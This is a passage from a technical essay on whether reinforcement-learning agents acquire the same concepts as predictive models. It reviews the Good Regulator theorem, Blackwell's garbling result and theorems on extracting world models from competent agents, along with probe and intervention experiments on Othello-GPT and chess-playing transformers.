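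The number of goals matters less than how different they are. A value function that is a weighted sum of earlier ones adds no constraint, so a model can satisfy a thousand goals that all ignore the colour of the walls and still get the colour wrong. Similarly, if no policy ever takes some action, the value functions don't constrain what the model predicts about that action. The theorem takes the states as given and describes what a model must predict about them. Grimm and colleagues leave open whether value equivalence would lead an agent to represent its observations in a particular way.

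When a model has limited capacity, the version that forecasts best may not be the best one for planning. Grimm and colleagues prove that the best forecaster in a restricted class of models may fail to be value equivalent even when another model in the class is. They trained limited-capacity models on data from an agent acting at random, some for likelihood and others for value equivalence, and tested the resulting policies. The models trained for value equivalence led to better policies in two simple games, especially at low capacity, and neural networks gave a similar result on a pole-balancing task. Grimm and colleagues also argue that value equivalence underlies MuZero, a game-playing system that plans with a learned model. Researchers have since tested MuZero's model directly.

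### Self-predictive representations

Many agents have no separate model to inspect, only an encoder that compresses the history into an internal state z. *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) sorts these encoders by what one could predict from z and the next action.

| Kind of encoder | What z is enough to predict |
|---|---|
| Observation-predictive | The expected reward and the next observation |
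| Self-predictive | The expected reward and the next internal state |
| Value-preserving | The optimal value of each action |

An observation-predictive encoder is also self-predictive if it updates its state from the previous state, the action and the new observation. A self-predictive encoder always preserves optimal values. The reverse isn't always true in either case. For example, if a camera in the building shows a lobby clock that has no effect on heating, an observation-predictive encoder has to include the time on the clock in its state, but a self-predictive one can leave it out.

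The middle row needs the requirement to predict rewards because, without it, an encoder could give the same z for every history. Such an encoder would predict its next state perfectly but contain no information about the history. Ni and colleagues show that preserving optimal values is enough to prevent this, because subtracting the discounted value of the next state from the value of the current action gives the expected reward.

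Self-prediction is a mediation condition because, given the agent's present internal state z and its action, the rest of the history doesn't help predict its next internal state. Since a mediator determines every redundant variable, z and the action together determine any concept that can be read off both from the history and from the next internal state. So an agent that will need to know about an open window three hours from now, and can't find out again in the meantime, must carry that information through every hour in between. This argument doesn't show whether the agent keeps a concept it will never need.

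Another reason for agents to predict is that it may help them learn. Ni and colleagues trained the same agent on simulated robots with each kind of encoder, and added between 16 and 256 irrelevant random numbers to its observations. As more were added, the performance of observation-predictive agents fell much faster than that of self-predictive ones. Agents trained on rewards alone did worst, although they never had to predict the irrelevant numbers. In 20 grid tasks that gave a reward only on completion, the observation-predictive agents learned fastest, followed by the self-predictive ones.

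These results measure rewards, so they don't show what each network represented. The random numbers were also independent from one moment to the next, so a perfect forecaster would not have needed to remember them. The results do suggest that an engineer may add a forecasting task simply to speed up learning, especially when rewards are rare. An agent trained this way could share a predictor's concepts even though its goal doesn't require them.

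### The Good Regulator theorem

In 1970, the cyberneticists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem under the title *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. If the theorem meant what its title suggests, any heating network that worked well would contain a model of its building.

In Conant and Ashby's theorem, a regulator sees the state S of a system and picks an action R, and S and R together produce an outcome Z. They call the regulator successful if the entropy H(Z) is as low as possible, and simple if it has no unnecessary randomness. They prove that a regulator with both properties chooses its action as a function of the state, R = h(S).

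The proof relies on entropy being strictly concave. If the regulator randomises in some state between actions with two different outcomes, shifting probability towards one of those outcomes must lower H(Z), so the regulator isn't optimal. An optimal regulator therefore produces a single outcome in each state. If several actions would produce that outcome, a simple regulator always uses the same one.

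Wentworth writes in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that the paper may have the "most misleading title and summary" he has seen in mathematics. Alfred Harwood's *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* notes that people still debate whether the paper shows what its title claims, despite more than 1,700 citations. The critics have a strong case:

- A function of the state needn't resemble a model of it. If the same valve setting is best in all weather, h is constant, and the theorem counts a valve stuck in that position as a model of the weather.
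- The regulator sees S directly, so it never has to work out anything hidden.
- Low entropy isn't the same as success in the ordinary sense. A room that stays at exactly 5°C all winter has an outcome with zero entropy.

The theorem yields only the loosest of the three criteria for state abstraction. The regulator must distinguish two states if they require different actions, and otherwise it can merge them.

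Wentworth repaired the theorem in two steps. The first step, which *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* summarises, replaces entropy with expected utility and gives the regulator only an observation X that carries information about the system's state S. An optimal regulator without unnecessary randomness then chooses its action as a function of the posterior P(S | X), the probability of each state given the observation. This answers the second and third objections but not the first, because a regulator that always takes the same action still meets this condition: a constant is a function of the posterior.

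In the second step, the regulator sees X and stores something about it in a memory M before it learns which of many goals it has to serve. It then chooses an action using only M and the goal. If the goals are varied enough, the smallest memory that allows optimal action for all of them has exactly one value for each distinct posterior.

If two observations give the same posterior, they call for the same action under every goal that concerns S, so the regulator's memory can merge them. If the posteriors differ, some event has a higher probability after one observation than after the other, say 70% against 40%. Suppose the regulator is offered a bet that costs 55p and pays £1 if the event happens. It should accept after the first observation and refuse after the second, but it can't do both if its memory has merged them. For any finite system, a set of goals with one such bet for each pair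 of different posteriors is varied enough to make the regulator keep them all distinct.

This gives a case where an agent must share a predictor's concepts. Let X be X₁, and let the later goals be bets about X₂. The smallest sufficient memory keeps exactly what X₁ reveals about X₂, so it mediates between X₁ and X₂. Ordinary rewards don't guarantee this premise about the agent. If there is an exact natural latent, the memory is that latent, up to relabelling, because mediation makes the forecast of X₂ depend on X₁ only through the latent, and redundancy ensures that two different values of the latent never lead to the same forecast. The agent also can't satisfy the theorem just by copying X₁, since its memory is the smallest sufficient one.

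This result has three qualifications. First, the memory records *which* posterior applies but not the probabilities in it. Suppose that in one building, one sensor reading implies an 80% chance of frost and another implies 10%, while in a second building the figures are 60% and 30%. One bit of memory, recording which reading occurred, is enough in either building. The probabilities must be somewhere in the agent, but they can be in the rule that turns memories and goals into actions. *Natural Abstraction*, an essay on which information different goals make worth keeping (not the topic page with the same title), makes this point against Wentworth's claim that the memory by itself contains the posterior. An engineer who looks only at the memory could learn which readings the agent distinguishes without learning what probabilities it assigns after each.

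Second, the theorem requires perfect performance. If two equally common observations give an event probabilities of 50% and 51%, merging them costs at most a quarter of a penny on average for each £1 bet of this kind. A loss that small may well never affect training. Third, the theorem doesn't specify what an agent should keep when its memory is too small for all the posteriors.

### What all goals have in common

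*Natural Abstraction* studies that last case. An agent sees the state of the world, passes one of a limited number of signals through a bottleneck, and acts on the signal alone. An **information structure** is a rule that assigns signals to states, possibly with some randomness. We can ask whether some information structures are better than others whatever the agent's goals are.

The statistician David Blackwell proved that one signal is at least as good as another for every goal if and only if the second is a **garbling** of the first. A garbling is made from the first signal alone, by merging some of its values or adding noise. Rounding a thermometer reading to the nearest degree is a garbling of the reading, and so is replacing the rounded reading with a random number one time in ten.

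The "if" half holds because somebody with the better signal can garble it themselves and then do whatever the other person does. The proof of the "only if" half treats a list of the probabilities of each action in each state as a point in space. The points that an agent can reach with a given information structure form a convex set. If the second structure isn't a garbling of the first, an agent with the second can reach a point outside the first structure's set, and a flat surface separates that point from the set. The direction perpendicular to the surface assigns a number to each pair of state and action. An agent whose goal is to maximize rewards equal to those numbers does better with the second structure.

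The condition is much stricter than carrying more information. Suppose the world is a grid of 12 equally likely cells in 3 rows and 4 columns. A signal that gives the column carries 2 bits, and one that gives the row carries 1.585 bits. But you can't work out the row from the column, so somebody who has to name the row is better off with the row signal, even though it carries less information.

If neither signal involves randomness, a structure sorts the cells into groups, and one sorting is a garbling of another only if it merges some of the other's groups. So if two different sortings have the same number of groups, neither is a garbling of the other. *Natural Abstraction* shows that each of the 86,526 ways to sort the 12 cells into three groups is the unique best choice for some goal. Across all possible goals, agents therefore agree on very little beyond preferring a finer version of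 the same sorting to a coarser one.

Considering most goals instead of all of them is of limited help. *Natural Abstraction* considers probability distributions over goals that treat certain outcomes symmetrically. On average, an agent then does at least as well with one structure as with another if the first can reach all the outcomes that the second can, after some permitted relabelling. The essay connects this to arguments that agents with many different goals tend to seek power, because in both cases the more useful option leaves more outcomes within reach. But if the distribution treats all 12 cells alike, only the sizes of the groups matter, so dividing the cells by row is no better than any other way of making three groups of four.

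Different goals favour the same memory only if they share some structure. Wentworth's repaired theorem lets goals depend only on a system S, and all goals then favour the same memory once it is large enough for every posterior. *Natural Abstraction* adds more shared structure by placing all the agents in a common world, where each action in each state leads to some outcome and the goals concern only outcomes. All goals can then prefer the same sorting of states even when the memory is far too small to describe the state completely.

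### More memory, different concepts

Even for an agent with a single goal, the best concept to keep at one memory size can be unrelated to the best one at another. In the grid of 12 cells, suppose an agent can name either the row, for a reward of 1 if correct, or the column, for a reward of 1.2 if correct. It sees the cell but must choose its answer using only the signal. The table gives the best average reward for each number of signals.

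| Number of signals | Always name a row | Always name a column | Sometimes one, sometimes the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.30 | – |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.05 |

With three signals, the agent should divide the cells by row. Three signals can identify only three of the four columns, so naming the column would earn a reward of 1.2 three quarters of the time, an average of 0.9. With a fourth signal, the agent can always identify the column and earn 1.2, so it should discard the row. Because the cells are equally likely, the row and column share no information, and an engineer who had worked out the three-signal agent's concepts would know nothing about the four-signal agent's.

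A predictor with the same amount of memory wouldn't necessarily match either agent. If its task is to forecast the cell, all 5,775 ways of dividing the cells into three groups of four, including the division into rows, preserve the same 1.585 bits.

Uncertainty about the goal can make matters worse at this size. Suppose the agent must store its signal before learning whether to name the row or the column, each with equal probability. The payments are the same as before. With three signals, dividing by row now earns 0.65 on average. The best division earns 0.70, and each of its groups is one whole column plus one cell from the fourth column, taken from a different row each time. Neither "row" nor "column" describes what this agent stores. It needs all 12 signals to answer every question correctly and earn the maximum of 1.1, and it then has both concepts.

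*Natural Abstraction* describes a world where the same reversal occurs for every goal. Its states have two independent features, one with four values and one with five. The agent can reach any target outcome by matching an action to either feature, but actions matched to the four-valued feature fail 1% of the time. With four signals, the agent does best to store the four-valued feature whatever its goal, because it then succeeds 99% of the time, against 80% if it stores the other. With five signals, it does best to store the five-valued feature, because actions matched to that feature always succeed. Agents with different goals would therefore store the same feature, as long as they had the same amount of memory.

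The essay also constructs a world where this doesn't happen. In that world, all goals favour the same division at four signals, and every best division at larger sizes refines it, so more capable agents add detail to the simpler agents' concepts without replacing them. Which pattern real environments follow remains an open question. The essay's model can't be used to answer it, because it treats the state, the signal and the outcome as unstructured sets. Wentworth's arguments for natural abstractions depend on structure that the model leaves out, such as the distance between parts of the world.

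Limits on memory may also constrain concepts less than these examples suggest. *Natural Abstraction* reports Wentworth's example of the DNA that trees of one species share. People who don't know the DNA sequence can still understand that it explains why the trees resemble one another, so they use the concept without storing its value. If agents often do this, a small memory need not force them to give up the concept, although nobody has yet formally modeled how far this holds.

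### Goals that separate a window from a cold day

An agent's concepts move towards a predictor's when the agent has to store information before knowing what it will be needed for, and when its possible goals together require it to distinguish all the forecasts that the predictor distinguishes. Its memory must be large enough to hold those distinctions. It helps if the memory is only just large enough, because the agent then has to discard everything else. A smaller memory can push the agent towards storing rows, columns or some odd mixture of the two.

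A single goal can require an agent to keep every posterior distinct. For example, an agent rewarded for accurate probability forecasts has a different best action for each posterior. Most goals require the agent to keep less. Suppose the heating network's best valve setting depends only on how much heat the room is likely to lose. The network has to keep the expected heat loss, but it can treat an open window and a cold day as the same whenever they imply the same loss. Letting tenants choose between 19°C, 20°C and 21°C would add goals but change little about what the network must keep, because it could use the same estimate to meet each target.

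If the network could also send somebody to shut the window, it would have to distinguish the two kinds of day, because sending somebody would help on only one of them. Adding this one option would do more to give the network the predictor's concept than adding any number of new temperature targets.

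## What competent behaviour reveals about an agent's model

If the heating network sends somebody to shut the window on the right days, we can infer without looking inside the network that it can distinguish an open window from a cold day. Two theorems extend this kind of inference by showing how to reconstruct a model of the whole environment from an agent's choices. One applies to agents that cope with many changes to their environment, and the other to agents that can achieve many goals in a single environment.

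### Choices in altered environments

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) studies an agent that makes one decision after seeing part of its environment. A causal model of that environment lists its variables, which variables directly influence which others, and the probabilities involved. It therefore predicts what will happen if somebody sets a variable from outside.

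A **distribution shift** is a change in the probabilities an agent faces after training. Richens and Everitt consider shifts in which somebody changes a variable without regard to the others, for example by fixing its value or flipping it, and random mixtures of such changes. The agent knows which shift has occurred but can't retrain. Its **regret** is the expected reward it loses by not choosing optimally:

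regret = E[reward under the best policy] − E[reward under the agent's policy]

The theorem is that, for almost every such decision problem, the optimal choices under all these shifts determine the causal model of every variable that influences the reward, directly or indirectly. If the agent has a small regret, its choices determine an approximate model. The errors in this model grow in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may go undetected. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a variable that alters the spread of some quantity when only the quantity's average affects the reward.

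Suppose a pipe in the office building sometimes freezes overnight, and an agent decides each evening whether to book a plumber for the morning. The agent earns 1 if it books a plumber and the pipe freezes, or if it doesn't book one and the pipe doesn't freeze. Otherwise it earns 0. An engineer wants to know what the agent's choices imply about an open window.

The engineer can announce a mixture in which somebody opens the window with probability q and otherwise thaws the pipe. If an open window freezes the pipe 80% of the time, the pipe is frozen with probability 0.8q, so the agent should start booking the plumber once 0.8q passes 0.5, which happens at q = 0.625. An engineer who doesn't know the 80% figure can recover it by finding the q at which the agent's choice changes and dividing 0.5 by that q. The engineer can recover the rest of the model by using other mixtures.

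| With probability q, somebody | Otherwise, somebody | Choice changes at q = | Implied chance of a frozen pipe in the first case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the window | Thaws the pipe | 0.625 | 80% |
| Shuts the window | Freezes the pipe | 0.556 | 10% |
| Leaves the building alone | Freezes the pipe | 0.909 | 45% |

The first two rows show that the window affects the pipe. The third implies that the window is open on half of all nights, since 45% is midway between 80% and 10%. The agent's reward depends only on the pipe and the booking, but its choices reveal how often people leave the window open.

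They also separate causes from mere correlations. The reading of a thermometer strapped to the pipe would correlate strongly with freezing. But if somebody forced the reading down, the agent's choice wouldn't change, because the reading has no effect on the pipe.

Regret makes these figures less precise. An agent with a regret of up to 0.1 may choose wrongly whenever the chance of a frozen pipe is between 45% and 55%. If its choice changes at q = 0.625, the engineer can conclude only that an open window freezes the pipe between 72% and 88% of the time.

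The theorem also limits what an agent can learn from logs. Records of windows and frozen pipes show that the two are correlated, but not which influences the other. Richens and Everitt point out that no training method can produce an agent that copes with all these shifts unless its data and other assumptions are enough to determine the direction of influence.

The heating network doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. Its actions change the rooms, while the theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the variables that determine the reward. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to agents that do affect them, because the restriction mainly simplifies the proof. The other condition, that the agent must cope with every change to every variable, is harder to relax. Very few agents meet it, and one that copes with fewer changes will presumably reveal only part of the causal model.

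### Goals made of several steps

The second theorem keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) build goals from simple conditions on the state of the environment and the agent's action. Each condition must hold now, at the next step, or eventually. A sequential goal is a list of conditions that the agent must meet in order, and its **depth** is the number of conditions. A composite goal is met when the agent achieves any one of several sequential goals. For instance, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a series of repairs on a machine or find an engineer and report the fault.

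The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. These probabilities don't change over time.
- Some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other, and there are at least two actions.
- The agent sees the full state and doesn't randomise.
- For every composite goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The number δ is its **failure rate**.

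A failure rate of 50% means that the agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent. It can still fail most of the time at goals that are hard for any agent.

From such an agent's policy, an engineer can estimate the probability P of reaching any chosen state after taking a chosen action in another. Suppose the engineer wants the probability that a cold room is comfortable an hour after the agent opens the valve. The procedure is as follows:

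1. Pick a number of trials, say ten, and a threshold k. In each trial, the agent must return to the cold room and open the valve.
2. Give the agent a composite goal with two options. It can open the valve now and then get a comfortable room in *at most* k of the ten trials, or shut the valve now and then get one in *more than* k.
3. Look at the agent's first action, which shows which option it has chosen.
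4. Raise k until the agent changes from the second option to the first. Dividing this k by the number of trials gives an estimate of P.

The agent can't influence how a trial turns out, because the goal fixes both the state and the action. It can always get back to the cold room eventually, and there is no time limit. So its best chance of achieving each option is the chance that ten independent trials produce at most k successes, or more than k. If P is 80%, the chances are as follows.

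| Threshold k | At most k | More than k | Options open to an agent with δ = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 32% | 68% | More than 7 |
| 8 | 62% | 38% | Either |
| 9 | 89% | 11% | At most 9 |

A perfect agent changes its choice at k = 8, which gives an estimate of 0.8. An agent with a failure rate of 50% may change at 8 or 9, so the estimate is 0.8 or 0.9.

Each trial adds two conditions to the goal and the first action adds one, so ten trials give a depth of 21. Richens and colleagues prove that, for agents competent up to depth n,

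|estimate − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P is 80%, a perfect agent's choices determine it to within 0.13 at depth n = 21 and to within 0.04 at n = 201. A failure rate δ of 90% roughly triples both errors. At any fixed failure rate, the error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, so even an agent that usually fails reveals an accurate model if it maintains that rate on long enough goals. When δ is small and n is large, the error has one part proportional to δ/√n and another proportional to 1/n, so it falls faster for nearly perfect agents.

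For rare events, the bound is much weaker relative to the true probability. If P is 0.1%, a perfect agent at depth 201 could still be off by 0.3 percentage points, or three times the true value. An agent can therefore be very competent without a useful estimate of how often a pipe bursts.

### Why one-step goals reveal so little

Richens and colleagues also consider agents whose goals concern only the next state. Even perfect behaviour on all such goals doesn't narrow the range of possible values for any single transition probability, because the agent only has to know which action is most likely to produce the desired state. For example, it will open a valve whether opening and shutting it make the room comfortable 80% and 55% of the time, or 8% and 5%. If every action has the same effects, any policy is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

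This result depends on the goals being all-or-nothing. The bets in Wentworth's repair of the Good Regulator theorem also concern a single event, but their prices can vary, so accepting a bet shows that the agent's probability for the event is at least a certain value. The plumber example uses a known probability q in a similar way. In a composite goal, the threshold on repeated trials serves the same purpose, so the goal needs many steps.

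Adding tenants' temperature targets therefore wouldn't reveal much about the heating network's model if each target concerned only the next hour. Goals such as "make this room comfortable in at most eight of the next ten attempts" would reveal more.

### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested the extraction on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action could lead to at most five states. They trained ten agents on each of several amounts of random behaviour, from 500 to 10,000 steps, and then tried to recover the environment's probabilities from the agents' policies alone. The table shows the average error for some of the settings.

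| Steps of experience | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 200 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.073 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely on some goals, so its worst-case failure rate was 100% and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The method still recovered fairly accurate probabilities from agents with a low *average* failure rate. As agents became able to handle deeper goals at an average failure rate of 4%, the error fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the depth, as in the theorem.

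But these agents already had explicit models. Each one estimated the environment's probabilities from its experience and then planned with them. The experiment therefore shows that an engineer can recover a model from the behaviour of an agent that has one. It doesn't test whether an agent trained without an explicit model would acquire one.

The table also suggests that the remaining error comes mostly from the agents. Asking about deeper goals stops helping at around depth 200, while more experience continues to help. An agent with 10,000 steps has tried each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times. If it estimates a probability of about 0.2 from 100 tries, its average error will be about 0.03, which is roughly where the last row levels off.

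### Random choices, simpler goals and hidden states

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, relaxes several of the assumptions, first by allowing the agent to randomise. An agent that flips a coin between the two options of a composite goal always succeeds at least half as often as the best agent, without knowing anything about the environment. Extracting a world model from a randomising agent therefore requires a failure rate below 50%. With that restriction, the error still shrinks with the square root of the depth, although the bound is looser.

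Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't randomise. The original composite goals list every possible order of successes and failures. With the simpler goals, the agent chooses between a run of one outcome and a run of the other. Richens and colleagues used goals of this kind in their experiment.

Suppose opening the valve fails to warm the cold room 20% of the time. A perfect agent prefers the goal of seven successes in a row, which has a 21% chance, to the goal of a single failure, but it prefers the single failure to eight successes in a row, which has a 17% chance. From these two choices alone, the engineer can infer that the failure probability is between 18.8% and 20.3%. Cifuentes proves that the error with such goals shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than the original bound. So the agent can be less general than the first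 version of the theorem required, although it still has to handle deep goals about every transition the engineer wants to recover.

Cifuentes proves that the extraction still works under partial observability, where the agent sees only an observation that depends on the state, even if every state looks the same. The goals in the proof require the agent to visit a state and take an action there, with no deadline, and an agent that moves at random will eventually do so. The agent needs knowledge only for its first choice, when it decides which option is more likely to succeed.

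This works because the goals still refer to the true states. The agent can achieve such a goal without finding out that it has. Cifuentes notes that the result can fail if goals refer to observations instead, since an agent that always sees the same thing doesn't need to know how the hidden states change. A time penalty might also break the proof, because moving at random would no longer be optimal.

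A heating network's goals are nearly always about readings. For such goals, two buildings that produce the same readings after every sequence of valve settings have the same optimal policies, even if their hidden workings differ. An engineer could therefore recover at most what Baltieri and colleagues call the environment channel, the probabilities of observations given actions. Cifuentes leaves open how much of the environment can be recovered in this case. Even a complete answer would establish agreement only on observables, and the engineer would still need the translation theorem to draw conclusions about any hidden variable, such as the window.

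### From a policy to a concept

The argument for shared concepts requires that the predictor and the agent assign the same probabilities to the observables, and that the agent's internal state mediate between those observables. The two theorems help establish the first requirement. If engineers train a predictor on data with randomly varied actions, its probabilities should approach the true ones. A broadly competent agent's choices also determine probabilities close to the true ones, even for actions it rarely takes. The predictor's and the agent's probabilities must therefore be nearly the same.

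Near agreement isn't always enough, as the example of Alice and Bob's two copies of a 1,000-bit file showed. It failed there because they had different views about a rare mismatch, and the extraction bound is also weakest for rare events.

Richens and colleagues argue that their method recovers the true probabilities of the environment, which a random agent's behaviour wouldn't reveal. This is their reply to the objection that anyone can attribute a model to any behaviour after the fact. The statistician Leonard Savage's representation theorem does something similar by fitting beliefs and preferences to an agent whose choices are consistent enough, and Richens and colleagues accept that one could fit such beliefs even to an agent that acts at random.

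This reply seems right, but it makes the theorem less useful for finding out what an agent believes. Levine describes a delivery drone whose map labels a highway as the delivery address. The drone isn't competent in the theorem's sense, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent is nearly optimal *according to its own model*, the same procedure recovers that model, mistakes included. But this version assumes that the agent has a model, which the original theorem was meant to prove.

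The extracted model also has no latents. It is a table of probabilities for moving between states, and the engineer chose those states before asking the first question. Somebody could compute natural latents from the table, but the table doesn't show whether the agent uses them.

Richens and colleagues argue that any sufficiently capable agent must encode a world model in its activations, because its policy is a function of those activations. This is true of the activations taken together over many goals, but at any one moment the agent has to work out only its next action. When the threshold is eight successes in ten, its first choice reveals at most one bit, and the engineer can get the figure of 80% only by comparing its choices at several thresholds. An agent could in principle keep a huge table of goals and first actions, with no entry that stands for a probability.

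This table wouldn't meet Li and colleagues' stricter criteria for a world model. But those criteria cover only the present state of the world, while Richens and colleagues define a world model as a set of predictions about what actions will do. An agent could therefore have one kind of model without the other. In a fully observed environment, the agent's input already contains the state, so finding the state in its activations wouldn't show that it had learned anything.

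Interpretability researchers often test whether an internal variable matters by changing it and checking whether the agent acts as if the world had changed. Richens and colleagues warn that this can be circular, because assuming that an agent will respond consistently comes close to assuming that it has a causal model. The experiment is still informative if it could have shown that the agent responds inconsistently.

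Neither theorem proves that the agent's internal state mediates. In both, the agent learns its task before it has to choose, so it doesn't have to store information for an unknown future task. An agent that can see the full state may remember only how many trials it has completed and look up everything else when it needs it. That count leaves out almost all the information that the readings in two rooms share, so it doesn't mediate between them.

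In an even more extreme case, an optimal agent for the goals in Cifuentes's proof can make its first choice and then move at random, without remembering anything it sees. Its internal state could then be constant, so its mediation error would equal all the information that the observations share. An engineer could still work out the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's first choices.

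## Evidence from games and simulated environments

An agent's choices can show that it distinguishes an open window from a cold day, but not whether it has an internal variable for the window. Researchers have to look inside the network to find that out. Most of the useful experiments use games or small simulated worlds, because a program can calculate the world's true state at every step, and researchers can compare it with the network's internal state.

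### Probes and interventions

A **probe** is a small model that predicts some feature of the world from a network's activations, the numbers its internal units produce for a given input. In the office building, an engineer could record the heating network's activations on days when somebody noted whether the window was open, and then fit the formula

P(window open | h) = σ(w · h + b)

h is the list of activations, w and b are numbers to fit, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. This is a linear probe, because it only adds up weighted activations. If it works on days that the engineer held back from the fitting, the activations contain information about the window in a simple form.

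Like any forecast made from h, the probe has an average log loss of at least H(window | h). A probe with low loss therefore shows that a translation from the network's state to the concept exists and is easy to compute. The translation theorem guarantees only that such a translation exists for Bob's latent. A probe with high loss is much weaker evidence, because a different kind of function might have succeeded.

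Researchers usually run the same probe on a network with random weights and on the raw input. Li and colleagues propose the comparison with the raw input as the test for a learned world model. In their example, word vectors fail this test because simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear version of the facts the vectors capture, such as which city is the capital of which country.

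No probe can show that the network *uses* the information. For that, researchers need an **intervention**, which changes the activations and checks what happens to the output. The simplest kind pushes them along the probe's direction:

h′ = h + αw

If the heating network then sends somebody to shut a window that is already shut, the direction affects behaviour as a window variable should. A large push in any direction will disrupt a network, so a change in the output isn't enough by itself. In the convincing experiments, researchers predict which new behaviour should appear. Even then, the network may also be able to reach the same decision without using the variable.

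### A predictor of Othello moves

The best-known experiment of this kind uses Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A legal move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to continue lists of moves such as "C4, E3". The network, Othello-GPT, has eight layers, which process the input one after another. It was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, without being given the board or the rules.

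Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. To rule out memorisation, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

Linear probes for the colour of each square were wrong on at least 20% of squares. A two-layer probe was wrong on only 1.7%, compared with about 26% on a network with random weights. The researchers then adjusted the activations until this probe reported a different colour on one square. The network's top predictions now differed from the legal moves on the altered board by an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. The method worked equally well on boards that no legal game can reach (0.06 errors against 2.59), which is strong evidence because the network can't have seen anything similar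 in training.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect the wrong concept. The network represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was right on 99.6% of squares, compared with 75% for "black", "white" and "empty". A disc is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is yours and white is to move. No weighted sum of "mine" and "black to move" can express that rule. An engineer who tried only the linear probe for colour would have concluded that Othello-GPT had no clear representation of the board.

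Using the right concept also simplified the intervention. Adding one vector at each layer was enough to change who owned a disc and left an average of 0.10 errors.

Later experiments suggest the result isn't limited to one network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the same random games. All seven predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time, and they learned very similar board features. But their error rate rose to between 3% and 6% when they had to produce two moves in a row.

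### How much of the board a predictor needs

The network seems to find legal moves both by working out the board first and by using a shortcut that doesn't need the complete board. The results above could suggest only the first method, and *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) still summarises the research in this way. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often had the right legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. A shortcut may be enough late in the game, when most squares are full and a larger share of the empty ones are legal. Interventions on the board still worked in these positions, which suggests that the network was also using the board.

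Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested what a predictor carries over to new tasks. They gave every Othello board a random label of 0 or 1, trained networks on a small number of labelled games, and looked at the labels the networks gave to other games. If a network generalises from the board, it should give the same label to two games that reach the same board, and it should usually not give consistently matching labels to different boards. A transformer previously trained on Othello moves scored 0.62 out of 1 at telling boards apart, while the same type of network without this earlier training scored 0.84.

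Learning to predict moves made the network more likely to merge different boards, and it tended to merge boards that allow the same legal moves. Vafa and colleagues also trained networks to output the board itself. When the predicted board was wrong, it often still had exactly the same legal moves as the true board.

This is consistent with the probe results. A probe that is 99.6% accurate per square still gets at least one square wrong on about a quarter of boards, if its mistakes are independent. A probe also learns from far more examples than Vafa and colleagues gave their networks, so it can pick out information that has little influence on how the network generalises.

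The merging is harder to reconcile with the theory of prediction. Two boards with the same legal moves now will usually have different legal moves later, so they are different predictive states. A predictor that had to forecast the rest of the game from a single internal state would need to represent them differently. But a transformer receives the whole list of moves again at every turn. Its last activations only have to mediate between the past and the next move, because it can use the list again to predict later moves.

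Networks that carry a single state from one step to the next don't have this option. In a simpler environment, where the network follows a marker moving along a line of five positions, these networks all generalised from the true position better than the transformer. The pattern is less clear in Othello, where one of these networks scored slightly worse than the transformer at telling boards apart. It still seems reasonable to expect fuller concepts from a predictor with a bottleneck over time.

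Vafa and colleagues found a more extreme case in simulated solar systems. A transformer with 109 million parameters forecast the planets' positions almost perfectly. After further training to output the force of gravity on each planet, it predicted the forces poorly. The formulas that best fitted its predictions made no physical sense and differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

The choice of concept may explain part of this failure. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but the mass of a small planet hardly affects its path, so a network that forecasts positions would gain little accuracy by representing it. It is harder to explain this way why different samples gave different formulas. Anyone using this predictor as a guide to an agent's concepts would be wrong to infer from its good forecasts that it contained Newton's laws.

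### Predictors of human chess games

Othello-GPT learned from random games, in which neither player was trying to win. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two transformers on text records of 16 million human chess games. The larger one, with 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. It also beat the chess program Stockfish at its weakest setting in 64% of games, although it was trained only to predict the next character.

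Linear probes identified the piece on each square with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75% on a network with random weights. Karvonen then chose a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted that piece's direction from the activations. After this edit, 92% of the network's next moves were legal on the board without the piece. Only 40.5% were legal without the edit, mostly because the network often still moved the missing piece. The edit also blurred the network's representation of some other pieces.

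The same network represented the players' skill. A probe could tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on the random network. Karvonen also found a direction for skill and added it to the activations.

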